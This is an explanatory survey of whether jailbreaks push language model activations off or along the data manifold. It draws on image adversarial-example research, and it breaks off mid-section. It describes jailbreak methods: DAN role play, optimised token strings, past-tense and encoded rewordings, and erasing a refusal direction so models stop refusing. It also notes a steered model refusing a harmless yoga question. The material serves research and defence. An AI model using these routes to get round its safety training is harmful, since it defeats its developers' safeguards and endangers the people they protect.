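# Whether jailbreaks push language model activations off the data manifold or along it

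## Jailbreaks, activations and the data manifold

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a safety-trained language model to give help it would normally refuse. Companies train chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude to refuse requests such as those for help with a crime, but since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, users and researchers have kept finding wordings that get the help anyway. To explain why these wordings work, researchers have studied the models' activations, the lists of numbers that a model computes from a prompt and uses to produce its answer. On one account, a jailbreak pushes the activations into regions that ordinary text never produces, where training did not determine how the model should behave. On another, the activations stay among those of ordinary text, but in a part that safety training missed. The terms come from research on image classifiers, where the set of realistic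 images is called the "data manifold" and attacks are classed as off it or on it.

### From text to activations

A language model cuts a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It looks up each token in a table and replaces it with an embedding, a vector of typically several thousand numbers. The model then passes these vectors through a stack of layers, keeping one vector for each token position. Vicuna-7B, a small open model often used in jailbreak research, has 32 layers.

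Each layer has two parts. The attention part reads the vectors at the current position and at all earlier ones, so that information about one word can reach another. The feed-forward part works on one position at a time. Neither part overwrites the vector; each adds its output to what is already there. In the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), the vector $h_\ell$ at a given position after layer $\ell$ is

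$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

Researchers call this running vector the residual stream, a term that Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) popularized. An activation is the value of the residual stream at one layer and one token position. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, picks the next token, appends it to the text and starts again.

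A prompt of 500 tokens in a 32-layer model therefore produces about 16,000 activations, and most studies look at only a few of them. Chat templates put a few marker tokens between the user's message and the model's reply. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) concentrated on the activations at these tokens, where the model has read the whole request but has not begun to answer. When a paper plots "the activation of a prompt", it usually means one vector per layer, taken at or near these tokens.

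### Safety training and refusal

Pretraining teaches a chat model to predict text from a large and varied corpus. Further training teaches it to follow instructions, and safety training teaches it to refuse certain kinds of request, typically by rewarding responses that human raters or other AI systems prefer. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) stress in *Jailbroken* that pretraining uses a larger and more diverse dataset than safety training, so the model has many abilities that safety training does not cover.

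Arditi and colleagues found a direction in chat models' activations that strongly affects whether they refuse requests. To find it, they subtracted a model's average activation over 128 harmless instructions from its average over 128 harmful ones. They did this at each layer and marker position and kept the difference vector that worked best. When they erased the component along that direction from every activation, 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters largely stopped refusing harmful requests. When they added the vector, the models refused harmless requests too. For example, one model refused to list the health benefits of yoga, and its answer said the information could be dangerous. Adding a chosen vector to a model's activations while it runs is called steering.

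The single direction turned out to be a simplification. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 sets of prompts, covering refusals on safety grounds, refusals for lack of ability and several other kinds. The cosine similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular, but steering along any of them raised the refusal rate in much the same way. Zhao and colleagues (2025), as described in *Minionese* (2026), found that models appear to represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it, so a jailbreak can suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful.

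### What jailbreaks look like

The first widely shared jailbreaks were written by hand, and many relied on role play, asking the model to act as a character with no rules. The best known of these characters is DAN, short for "Do Anything Now". *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen et al., 2023) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that users had posted on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites between December 2022 and December 2023. The prompts averaged 555 tokens, about one and a half times the length of regular prompts. Five of them had an attack success rate of 0.95 against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, meaning that they obtained harmful answers to 95% of harmful requests. The oldest of those five had been online for more than 240 days.

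Optimised strings are produced by an algorithm that searches over individual tokens for a sequence that, attached to a harmful request, makes a refusal less likely. The search doesn't select for readable text, so the result is usually gibberish. GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) is the standard example. In other attacks, a second language model repeatedly rewrites the request based on the target's responses, which produces fluent prose. Of these attacks, researchers test against PAIR most often. *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) divides the field into these two types, token-level attacks and prompt-level attacks.

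Some jailbreaks are simple. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) note that some models refuse a complex optimised string but comply when the same request is written in the past tense or in a language with little training data. Such prompts don't look like attacks. Wei and colleagues found a related weakness for requests written in a text encoding that the models had learned in pretraining. Most people can't read an encoded request at a glance, but text of that kind does occur on the web.

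Finally, an attacker who runs the model on their own hardware can change its embeddings or later activations directly. The embedding table contains a finite number of points, so a slightly shifted embedding almost never matches one of them and therefore almost never corresponds to any text. Changing activations at a later layer is called steering. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves, under practical assumptions, that steered activations almost surely match those of no prompt. These interventions are not strictly jailbreaks, since they involve no special prompt. They matter here because researchers use them to probe and train models, and because the results are easy to overinterpret. A model that gives way under steering may not give way to any text.

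### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

Much of the thinking about jailbreaks comes from work on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model err without changing the correct answer. In the classic case, an attacker changes the pixels of a correctly classified photograph by amounts too small for a person to notice, and the classifier confidently gives a wrong label.

The standard defence is adversarial training, in which the model trains on the worst alterations that the trainer can find. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it the form that most later work uses:

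$$\min_\theta \; \operatorname*{mean}_{(x,\,y)\text{ from }\mathcal{D}} \; \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} \; L(x+\delta,\, y;\, \theta)$$

Here $x$ is an input and $y$ its correct label, drawn from the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$; $\theta$ are the model's parameters; $L$ is the loss, which is large when the model does badly; and $\delta$ is a perturbation from a permitted set $\mathcal{S}$, such as all changes that move no pixel by more than a fixed amount. The inner maximisation finds the permitted perturbation that raises the loss most, as an attacker would, and the outer minimisation chooses parameters that keep the loss low under that perturbation. In practice, training alternates between attacking the current model and updating it on the attacked inputs.

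If the loss is small for every $\delta$ in $\mathcal{S}$, no permitted attack on those inputs succeeds. This guarantee is strong but was hard to achieve. The best models of Mądry and colleagues kept more than 89% accuracy on handwritten digits against their strongest attacks, but only 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The guarantee also doesn't cover perturbations outside $\mathcal{S}$ or inputs far from the training data, which can only be a finite sample of $\mathcal{D}$.

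Jailbreaks fit this scheme imperfectly. Wei and colleagues note that jailbreaks are meant to bring out an unsafe capability, whereas adversarial examples are meant to cause a mistake. They add that jailbreaks tend to be readable and to work across many requests. Because there is no correct label to preserve, adversarial training for language models uses a different target, which Hu and colleagues call output safety and which requires the model to avoid harmful content regardless of the prompt. The set $\mathcal{S}$ then often consists of small shifts to the token embeddings, which are much easier to search over than text.

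### Manifolds, dimension and codimension

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has three numbers per pixel, so it can be written as a list of 150,528 numbers, or a single point in a space of 150,528 dimensions. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) repeats the familiar observation that pixels chosen at random hardly ever make a meaningful image. Photographs occupy a tiny part of the space, but they are not isolated points, because brightening the scene or shifting the camera a little produces another very similar photograph.

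*A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux, 2025) uses 698 pictures of one sculpted face, each 64 by 64 pixels. Each picture is a point in 4,096 dimensions, but three numbers determine it, two for the camera's position and one for the light. The possible pictures form a manifold, which is a smooth set where a few coordinates are enough to describe the region around any point. The number of coordinates is the manifold's intrinsic dimension, here 3. The dimension of the surrounding space is the ambient dimension, here 4,096. The codimension is the difference, here 4,093.

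Nobody knows the intrinsic dimension of real photographs, and estimates disagree. Pope and colleagues put it between 26 and 43 for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, using a method based on distances between neighbouring images. That is probably too low. *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* (2025) cites later work reporting that this type of estimate falls severely short. It also cites a newer method that gives 66 for images of the handwritten digit 1 and 152 for the digit 9, where the older method had given 7 to 13 for the whole set of digits. Even 152 is far below the 784 pixels of a digit image, so the codimension is large on either estimate. The manifold hypothesis, the idea that real data lie on or near such a surface, remains an assumption, and Pope and colleagues describe it as controversial for natural images.

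Codimension is the number of independent directions that lead off the manifold. At any picture of the sculpted face, three independent directions change the camera or the light, and the other 4,093 lead to images that are not pictures of that face under any camera and light. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) uses codimension to explain adversarial examples. A classifier sees training data only on the manifold, so it can learn to label every point there correctly and still be wrong a short distance away. The training data did not constrain it in the perpendicular directions, and high codimension gives an attacker many of them to try. An input that leaves the manifold is called off-manifold, and one that stays within it is called on-manifold. Researchers dispute which term describes real adversarial images.

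### Two pictures of a jailbreak

The argument is easy to extend to language models, though the extension may not be sound. An activation is also a point in a space of thousands of dimensions, and the activations from ordinary text presumably occupy only part of that space. If safety training shaped the model's behaviour only near the activations that occurred during training, an attacker may be able to find a prompt whose activations are far from those.

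Gao, Geng and colleagues (2024) give a clear version of this first picture in *Shaping the Safety Boundaries*. They compared the activations of more than 30,000 benign, harmful and jailbreak prompts in Vicuna-7B. The harmful prompts that the model refused formed a cluster, and they drew what they call a safety boundary around it. They argue that jailbreaks push activations past this boundary into an "unmonitored space" where the model is less sensitive to harm. On this view, jailbreaks exploit a region where training never constrained the model. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) gives a milder version. It assumes that activations lie on a low-dimensional manifold and that jailbreaks carry them across the model's safety boundary for a few layers, which could happen without the activations leaving the manifold.

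In the second picture, a jailbreak is an ordinary input that safety training did not adequately cover. Wei and colleagues use the term mismatched generalisation for failures that can occur when a prompt is well within what pretraining covered but outside what safety training covered. The model can interpret the request but has not learned to refuse it in that form. Requests rephrased in the past tense are the clearest example. Hu and colleagues describe such prompts as valid, natural inputs just outside the training distribution, and they attribute the failure more to the finite sample used to approximate $\mathcal{D}$ than to the choice of $\mathcal{S}$. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) applies the same explanation to combinations of attacks that a model can resist individually.

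Both pictures place jailbreaks outside the region that safety training covered, but they disagree about whether ordinary text also goes there. "The manifold" can mean the region covered by safety training, the region occupied by ordinary text, or the set of all activations that any prompt can produce, so a claim that jailbreaks are "off-manifold" is unclear unless it specifies which one. Different attacks may also fit different pictures. A string of gibberish plausibly pushes activations outside the region of ordinary text, while a translated request plausibly keeps them within it. Role play may have less to do with geometry than with what Wei and colleagues call competing objectives, where the prompt brings the model's training to follow instructions into conflict with its training to refuse.

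Whether jailbreaks push activations off the data manifold or along it affects which defences will work. If jailbreaks push activations outside the range that ordinary text produces, a developer can detect the unusual activations, limit them or move them back, and ordinary users should notice little. If jailbreaks keep activations within that range, these defences will either miss them or interfere with legitimate requests, and the developer has to broaden safety training.

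## Whether adversarial images leave the data manifold

Researchers could test whether adversarial images leave the data manifold by using datasets whose manifold they knew exactly. A two-dimensional example shows why it seemed plausible that these images leave it.

### A classifier that fails only off the axis

Suppose the data manifold is the horizontal axis of a plane, so every training input has the form $(x_1, 0)$. The correct label is the sign of $x_1$. A linear classifier with weights $(1, 10)$ predicts the sign of $x_1 + 10x_2$. The second term is zero on the axis, so the classifier labels every point there correctly.

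At the point $(1, 0)$ the score is 1. An attacker who wants to change the answer has to push the score below zero, and the shortest way is to move directly against the weights. The distance is the score divided by the length of the weight vector:

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1^2 + 10^2}} \approx 0.0995$$

This step ends near $(0.99, -0.099)$, and 99% of its squared length is perpendicular to the axis. An attacker restricted to the axis would have to move a distance of 1, to the origin, where the correct label also changes. Projecting the misclassified point back onto the axis gives $(0.99, 0)$, which the classifier labels correctly again. Several image defences of the late 2010s relied on this kind of projection, and stronger attacks later defeated some of them.

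The weight of 10 keeps its initial value throughout training because its gradient is proportional to $x_2$, which is zero for every training point. Many small off-manifold weights can make the classifier as easy to fool as one large weight. If the data lay on one axis of a 101-dimensional space and each of the other hundred coordinates had a weight of 1, the shortest fooling step would again be 0.0995.

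The example assumes that the classifier is perfect on the manifold and that we know where the manifold is. Neither is true for photographs, and most disagreement about adversarial images stems from one of these two assumptions.

### Distance to a known manifold

By 2018 many researchers believed that adversarial images left the manifold, but hardly anyone had measured it. The manifold of a dataset is usually unknown, so Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) made their own dataset for *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*. They took the letters A to J from 1,000 fonts and randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated each one, which gave about a million images of 28 by 28 pixels. A program drew every image from its letter, font and six transformation numbers, so they knew the manifold exactly. They also used three existing datasets: EMNIST (handwritten characters), Fashion-MNIST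 (small pictures of clothes) and CelebA (photographs of faces, which the classifier had to sort into male and female).

Their main attack could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. For each image that fooled the classifier, they looked for the closest image on the manifold. On the synthetic letters, they kept the letter and font fixed and adjusted the transformation until the program's output was as close as possible to the adversarial image. The search almost always returned the original test image, so the distance to the manifold was about equal to the length of the whole perturbation. The perturbation had therefore left the manifold at nearly a right angle.

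EMNIST has no such program, so Stutz and colleagues approximated the manifold locally. They took the 50 nearest neighbours of each adversarial image and used the flat space that these neighbours span around the original image. The result was the same. They point out that the method can't serve as a detector because it needs the original image as well as the altered one.

They also give a theoretical reason to expect the right angle. A well-trained classifier has a loss close to zero everywhere on the nearby manifold. If the loss doesn't change along the manifold, its gradient is perpendicular to the manifold, and most attacks follow the gradient. In the two-dimensional example, the score changes slowly along the axis, so the shortest step tilts about 6 degrees from the right angle.

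The measurements show that ordinary adversarial images are off the manifold, but they don't show that attacks favour off-manifold directions over on-manifold ones. A perturbation in a random direction would also leave the manifold at nearly a right angle. Once the letter and font are fixed, only six of the 784 directions at a synthetic image lie along the manifold, so a random perturbation would be expected to have less than 1% of its squared length in those six. When the manifold is estimated from 50 neighbours, the expected share is still only about 6%.

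### Errors on the manifold

Stutz and colleagues then looked for adversarial images on the manifold. This takes some care, because a small move along the manifold can turn a handwritten 5 into a 6, and a classifier that then answers "6" is right. Their Definition 1 excludes such cases. An on-manifold adversarial example for an image $x$ with label $y$ is an altered image $\tilde{x}$ for which

$$f(\tilde{x}) \neq y \quad \text{but} \quad p(y \mid \tilde{x}) > p(y' \mid \tilde{x}) \;\text{ for all } y' \neq y$$

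Here $f$ is the classifier's prediction and $p$ is the true distribution of images and labels. The classifier must be wrong while the original label is still the most probable under $p$.

Because $p$ is unknown for real images, the researchers trained a separate generative model for each class as a substitute. Each model compresses an image into a code of ten numbers and can generate an image from any such code. The researchers assumed that every image generated by the model for "5" is a 5. The attack changes the code, and the model generates a new image from it. The resulting images differed from the originals in recognisable ways, such as a handwritten 8 losing its tail or a pullover losing its collar. They were much harder to find than ordinary adversarial images. Their quality also depended on the generative model, and on CelebA most of them did not look realistic.

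They trained classifiers on between 250 and 40,000 images, with five networks at each size. As the training set grew, the test error fell and the on-manifold attack succeeded less often, but the success rate of the ordinary attack, which produces off-manifold examples, barely changed. They concluded that on-manifold adversarial examples are generalisation errors, meaning ordinary mistakes on inputs that could have appeared in the test set.

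Training on on-manifold adversarial examples raised test accuracy, especially when training images were scarce. The gain was clear on the synthetic letters and smaller on EMNIST, and it faded on Fashion-MNIST, where the generative model matched the data less well. Ordinary adversarial training needed more data than normal training to reach the same accuracy, about 1.5 to 2 times as much on the synthetic letters.

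Even a very large test set can fail to reveal generalisation error. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues had already found an example in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018). They trained a network to tell which of two concentric spheres a point came from, using spheres in 500 dimensions with radii of 1 and 1.3. After training on 50 million points, the network made no errors on 20 million new ones.

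They then searched for errors on the spheres themselves. Starting from a random point, they took a small step that raised the loss, rescaled the point to its original radius and repeated this up to 1,000 times. The rescaling keeps the point on its sphere, so the correct label can't change. They found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. Almost every input had an error nearby, although errors were so rare that 20 million random test points included none.

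Gilmer and colleagues proved that this is unavoidable on their dataset. If a model classifies a share $p$ of the inner sphere correctly, the average distance $d(E)$ from a random point to the nearest error satisfies

$$d(E) \le O\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{n}}\right)$$

where $n$ is the number of dimensions and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The errors are farthest from everything else when they all sit together in one cap around a pole. In high dimensions, though, most of a sphere's surface lies close to the equator, so a cap that holds even 1% of the surface reaches almost that far. With $n = 500$ and an error rate of 1%, the average distance is at most about 0.10. To double it, the model would have to cut its error rate to about one in 600,000. They trained 60 networks of three designs, and the measured distances were always close to this limit.

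One of the three designs shows how a network can be accurate and still have errors everywhere. Its decision boundary is always an ellipsoid, which separates the two spheres perfectly if the length of every axis falls within a certain range. With unlimited training data, the network learned a perfect boundary and had no adversarial examples. With a million training points, many of the axes had lengths outside that range. A typical point has a small component along each of the 500 axes, so the errors in their lengths average out. An attacker can cause a misclassification by moving the point towards one of the wrong axes, so that its error is no longer averaged out.

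It is unclear how far this applies to photographs. A sphere in 500 dimensions is 499-dimensional, so its codimension is 1, and all but one of the independent directions at any point run along it. Photographs lie on a manifold with far fewer dimensions and a huge codimension. When Gilmer and colleagues repeated the experiment in fewer than 100 dimensions, they found no errors, although some may have existed. The estimate by Pope and colleagues for ImageNet is well below 100 dimensions, while newer estimates for single handwritten digits fall on either side of 100. At 40 dimensions and a 1% error rate, the formula allows an average distance of 0.37 to the nearest error. That is more than the gap of 0.3 between the spheres, so errors at that distance would hardly count as adversarial.

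### Counting directions

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell studied the opposite case, with manifolds of one or two dimensions inside spaces of up to several hundred. A classifier withstands every perturbation up to length $\epsilon$ if it is right everywhere within $\epsilon$ of the manifold, a region they call a tube. Adversarial training only covers balls of radius $\epsilon$ around the training points. They prove that the share of the tube's volume inside those balls is at most of the order of

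$$\frac{N \epsilon^k}{V} \left(\frac{2\pi}{c}\right)^{k/2}$$

where $N$ is the number of training points, $k$ the dimension of the manifold, $V$ its $k$-dimensional volume and $c$ its codimension. For a fixed training set, the share shrinks towards zero as $c$ grows. For a 20-dimensional manifold among the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, the last factor alone is about $10^{-27}$.

The theorem doesn't cover what a network does outside the balls, and in practice networks are somewhat robust at new points too. For example, the adversarially trained models of Mądry and colleagues withstood many attacks on unseen test images. The volume argument shows only that training on balls doesn't guarantee robustness.

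Their experiments support the weaker conclusion. They placed two classes on parallel planes a distance of 2 apart and adversarially trained a network on 450 points with perturbations of length up to 1. Shorter perturbations still fooled the network, and the length needed fell as the codimension rose. Training on 6,498 points reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training point, made no errors under the same attacks using only the original 450 points. High codimension therefore causes adversarial examples only if the learning method also leaves the off-manifold directions uncontrolled, as the linear classifier did in the two-dimensional example.

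They also measured the angles of perturbations for two classes on concentric circles. With the circles in a plane (codimension 1), 88% of perturbations were within 10 degrees of perpendicular to the circle. In codimensions 10, 100 and 500, the figures were 97%, 96% and 93%. In the plane, only 11% of random directions would be that close, but the perpendicular also points toward the other circle, so a perfect classifier would give the same result. In codimension 500, almost all random directions would be within 10 degrees of perpendicular.

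Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, use this geometry to explain how classifiers learn. They propose that the decision boundary lies almost flat against the image manifold. Diagrams of classifiers usually show it running between two clusters of images, with an attack pushing an image towards the other cluster. In their account, the boundary moves quickly towards the manifold early in training, which they call clinging. It then bends slightly, for example below the cat images and above the guacamole images, so that every training image ends up on the correct side. They call these bends dimples.

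The dimples can be shallow because the network's confidence can change steeply in the perpendicular directions, where there are no images to misclassify. An attacker therefore only has to cross a shallow dimple. This would explain why the perturbations are so small and why the change that makes the network classify a cat as guacamole doesn't look green. In this model, adversarial training makes the dimples deeper.

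Shamir and colleagues also use their model to explain an experiment in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas and colleagues, 2019). Ilyas and colleagues trained a network only on adversarial images with the wrong labels, such as cats labelled as guacamole and guacamole labelled as cats. It still classified a good share of normal test images correctly. They concluded that the perturbations contained real patterns that people don't notice but that help to predict the class, so an attack exploits something true about the data. Shamir and colleagues argue instead that the adversarial images form a slightly displaced copy of the manifold. The second network's boundary stays close to this copy, with dimples back towards the original, so it ends up near the first network's boundary. They say that the two explanations don't necessarily conflict.

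To test the model on real images, they trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it, and used it to estimate which directions at each image lie along the manifold. They then ran the same gradient attack three times: without restriction, with every step projected onto those directions, and with the part of every step along those directions removed. The off-manifold attack needed perturbations only 1% to 3% longer than the unrestricted attack. The on-manifold attack needed perturbations about 3.6 to 6.2 times as long, and on the smaller images these perturbations made visible changes, such as altering the shape of an aeroplane's wings as the attack turned it into a bird.

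Much of the difference follows from the number of directions available, so these results are weaker evidence for the model than they look. If a classifier is, on average, equally sensitive in all $n$ directions, an attacker restricted to $k$ of them keeps about $k/n$ of the gradient's squared length and therefore has to go about $\sqrt{n/k}$ times as far. Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *How Many Dimensions Are Required to Find an Adversarial Example?*, derived this relation from a linear model and found that standard attacks confined to a subspace follow it closely. For perturbations of Euclidean length up to $\epsilon$, attack success rises with $\epsilon\sqrt{k/n}$.

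The same calculation gives a baseline for the results of Shamir and colleagues. The table compares this baseline with two ratios from their results. The first is the length of an adversarial perturbation divided by the length of its on-manifold part. The second is the perturbation length that the on-manifold attack needed divided by the length that the unrestricted attack needed.

| Dataset | Pixel dimensions $n$ | Estimated manifold dimension $k$ | Expected by chance, $\sqrt{n/k}$ | Perturbation ÷ its on-manifold part | On-manifold ÷ unrestricted attack length |
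|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 16 | 7.0 | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 128 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 6.2 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 3,584 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 5.7 |

On CIFAR-10, the perturbations have a smaller on-manifold part than random directions would. The same is true on ImageNet, though the on-manifold part is only a little below chance. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it is almost twice as large as chance predicts, which Shamir and colleagues suggest is because even a linear classifier does well on MNIST. So the off-manifold attack did well mainly because nearly all directions are off-manifold, and there is little sign that these networks are especially steep in directions perpendicular to the manifold. The figures also don't fit the assumption that the loss is constant along the manifold, which would make the ratios far larger.

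An autoencoder's reconstruction should lie very close to the original image, but the reconstructions used to estimate the manifold were much farther from the test images than the adversarial images were. On CIFAR-10, an image and its reconstruction were on average 7.9 apart, whereas the unrestricted attack moved an image by only about 0.3. On ImageNet the figures were 38.8 and about 0.15. Shamir and colleagues used only the local directions of the reconstructed surface and applied them at the original image, which reduces the problem but does not remove it.

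### What adversarial training misses

If errors occur both on and off the manifold, a defence against one kind may not prevent the other. To test this, Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, trained the same networks in several ways and attacked each one by changing an image's pixels and, separately, by changing its code in a generative model. The table shows the networks' accuracy on CIFAR-10 under these attacks.

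| Training | No attack | Pixel attack | On-manifold attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 91.8% | 5.4% | 3.4% |
| Adversarial, on pixels | 80.7% | 50.2% | 8.5% |
| Adversarial, on the manifold | 78.9% | 3.2% | 26.7% |
| Both | 79.2% | 49.8% | 28.5% |

Training against either pixel attacks or on-manifold attacks helped against that kind but hardly at all against the other. On ImageNet, a network trained against pixel attacks kept 38.9% accuracy under them but only 7.2% under the on-manifold attack. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, training against both kinds worked almost as well as training against each alone, so there is no sign of a trade-off between them. The poor transfer from one attack to the other resembles the way some language models refuse a request containing an optimised string but comply with the same request in the past tense.

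The two-dimensional example suggests why this happens. Adversarial training uses the perturbation with the highest loss. In the example, that perturbation points almost straight off the axis, so training mostly reduces the weight of 10 and has little effect along the axis. Xiao and colleagues prove that for data drawn from a mixture of Gaussian distributions, where the manifold is known, adversarial training similarly concentrates on off-manifold directions and has little effect on directions along the manifold.

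They also claim that on-manifold attacks are stronger, which is harder to support. For networks with standard training, the pixel attack did slightly more damage on ImageNet and clearly more on MNIST, where it left accuracy at 3.9%, compared with 10.7% for the on-manifold attack. More importantly, one attack had a limit on changes to pixels and the other on changes to a generative model's code. A small change to the code can change many pixels by a lot, so an on-manifold image may be far from the original. Raising the code limit makes the on-manifold attack stronger, and there is no natural way to decide which code limit matches a given pixel limit. Stutz and colleagues found on-manifold errors hard to obtain, while Xiao and colleagues found them easy to obtain on CIFAR-10. Part of the disagreement may come from the generators and limits they chose.

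A second experiment by Xiao and colleagues is fairer because the on-manifold and off-manifold attacks use the same perturbation length and the same number of directions. They ranked the directions in CIFAR-10 by how much the training images vary along them, and treated the high-variance ones as a stand-in for the manifold. An attack confined to the top 500 directions reduced a standard network's accuracy to 12%, while one confined to the bottom 500 reduced it to 22%. An attack that could use all 3,072 reduced it to about 5%. This network was therefore more vulnerable in the directions where real images vary most. However, a flat 500-dimensional space only roughly approximates a curved manifold, and a different cut-off would change whether some of the same perturbations count as on or off the manifold.

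By 2022 there was little serious doubt that networks make errors both on and off the manifold. Ordinary pixel attacks produce images that are off the manifold under every approximation researchers tried, and searches restricted to the manifold also find errors. There was much less evidence that networks are more fragile off the manifold than on it, and comparisons with chance mostly fail to confirm this. Nor was it well supported that one kind of attack is stronger overall, because the result depends on the approximation and the attack budget. Whether an image is labeled on-manifold or off-manifold also depends on the approximation. A sharp photograph counts as off-manifold if the generative model produces blurred images. If the model produces unrealistic images, an attack on its latent code can leave the real manifold and still be labeled on-manifold.

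### How much of image space belongs to a class

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, study the set of all inputs that a network confidently assigns to a given class, usually with a probability above 0.9. They call this set the network's perceptual manifold for that class, and studying it doesn't require them to locate the manifold of real images. The set for "cat" includes photographs of cats and anything else that the network confidently classifies as a cat.

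To sample from the set, they start with an image of random noise and adjust its pixels to raise the probability of the class until it passes the threshold. They then estimate the dimension of the resulting collection in two ways. The participation ratio measures how evenly the samples spread over different directions:

$$d_{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the samples along the $j$-th principal direction. The ratio is 1 if all the samples lie on a line, and it equals the full number of dimensions if they vary equally in every direction. The other method, called two nearest neighbours, uses the distances from each sample to its two closest neighbours. It needs exponentially many samples in high dimensions, so its results for networks are only lower bounds.

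For a standard CIFAR-10 network with 94.8% accuracy, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of 3,072, and the neighbour method gave at least 500. For real images of one class, the two methods gave about 10 and 20. For an ImageNet network, the estimate was more than 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for real images. CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, gave similar results. A caption of random letters had as large a set as "a photo of a bedroom".

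If each class takes up nearly the whole space, any image will be close to a region that the network assigns to another class. Salvatore and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified model in which the set is an ellipsoid. Each dimension that the ellipsoid lacks adds about $1/6$ to its expected squared distance from a random point. In 3,072 dimensions, the expected squared distance falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for one that extends in every direction.

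Their theory predicts that more robust networks should have lower-dimensional classes, and they found this across 18 networks for CIFAR-10 and also on ImageNet. Even the most robust CIFAR-10 networks had participation ratios of about 250, compared with 10 for real images. Samples from nearly all the sets looked like noise, but a few from the lowest-dimensional classes of the most robust networks were recognisable as horses, dogs or deer.

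A network's output changes continuously with its input, so any image just inside the threshold can move slightly in every direction without leaving the set. Strictly speaking, the set therefore has all 3,072 dimensions in every network, robust or not. The participation ratio measures how widely the samples spread, which depends partly on how they were collected. Each sample begins as noise that varies equally in all directions. If a fragile network needs only a tiny change to classify the noise as a cat, the sample stays close to that noise and the ratio is near its maximum. This does show that images the network classifies as cats lie almost everywhere, but it is close to another measure of fragility, so some correlation with robustness is expected.

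The comparison with people is also uneven, because Salvatore and colleagues sampled the networks' classes by starting from noise but sampled the human classes from collections of photographs. People would also recognise a dog in a photograph with a little noise added in any of the 3,072 directions, so the set of images that a person would confidently call a dog is larger than the set of dog photographs. Nobody has measured how much larger. The human and network classes surely still differ greatly, since people don't see dogs in pure noise.

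On this account, most adversarial images are off the data manifold because most of the space is, and errors on the manifold are equally consistent with it. Salvatore and colleagues cite the on-manifold errors found by Stutz and colleagues as a reason why fragility off the manifold can't be the whole explanation. They suspect that language models have a similar problem, and that for any given next token, exponentially many strings of gibberish would make the model predict it confidently, but they tested only image models.

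## What "the manifold" can mean inside a language model

Image researchers agreed that the data manifold was the set of realistic images, though they disagreed about how to approximate it. For a language model's activations, "the manifold" can mean at least four things, and a jailbreak can be on the manifold in one sense and off it in another.

### Four sets of activations

Take one model, one layer and the last token position of the prompt, and write $h(s)$ for the activation that a prompt $s$ produces there. The reachable set contains the activation of every prompt that fits into the model:

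$$\mathcal{R} = \{\, h(s) : s \in \mathcal{V}^{\le K} \,\}$$

Here $\mathcal{V}^{\le K}$ is the set of all sequences of up to $K$ tokens from the vocabulary $\mathcal{V}$, including sequences nobody would ever write. The set is finite but enormous, since a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about $10^{102}$ prompts of 20 tokens. The term comes from control theory, and *What's the Magic Word?* (2023) applied it to the outputs that prompts can elicit from a model.

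The natural-text region consists of the activations that ordinary human text produces with appreciable probability. To define it, a researcher must choose a body of text and a probability below which an activation is too rare to include. The region is a volume, so it also includes points between the activations of actual texts, and most of those points don't exactly match the activations from any prompt.

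The benign region consists of the activations that harmless prompts produce. Developers fit most outlier detectors to it because harmless prompts are easy to collect. The region depends heavily on which prompts they collect, so a detector fitted to short English questions may treat Finnish or computer code as an outlier.

The safety-trained region consists of activations close to those the model produced during refusal training. Outsiders can rarely see the training data, so they usually approximate the region with activations from harmful prompts that the model refuses. The claim that jailbreaks fall outside the region is then partly circular, because a jailbreak is by definition a prompt that the model does not refuse.

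The table shows where four cases should fall, based on the definitions and what is known about training rather than on measurements.

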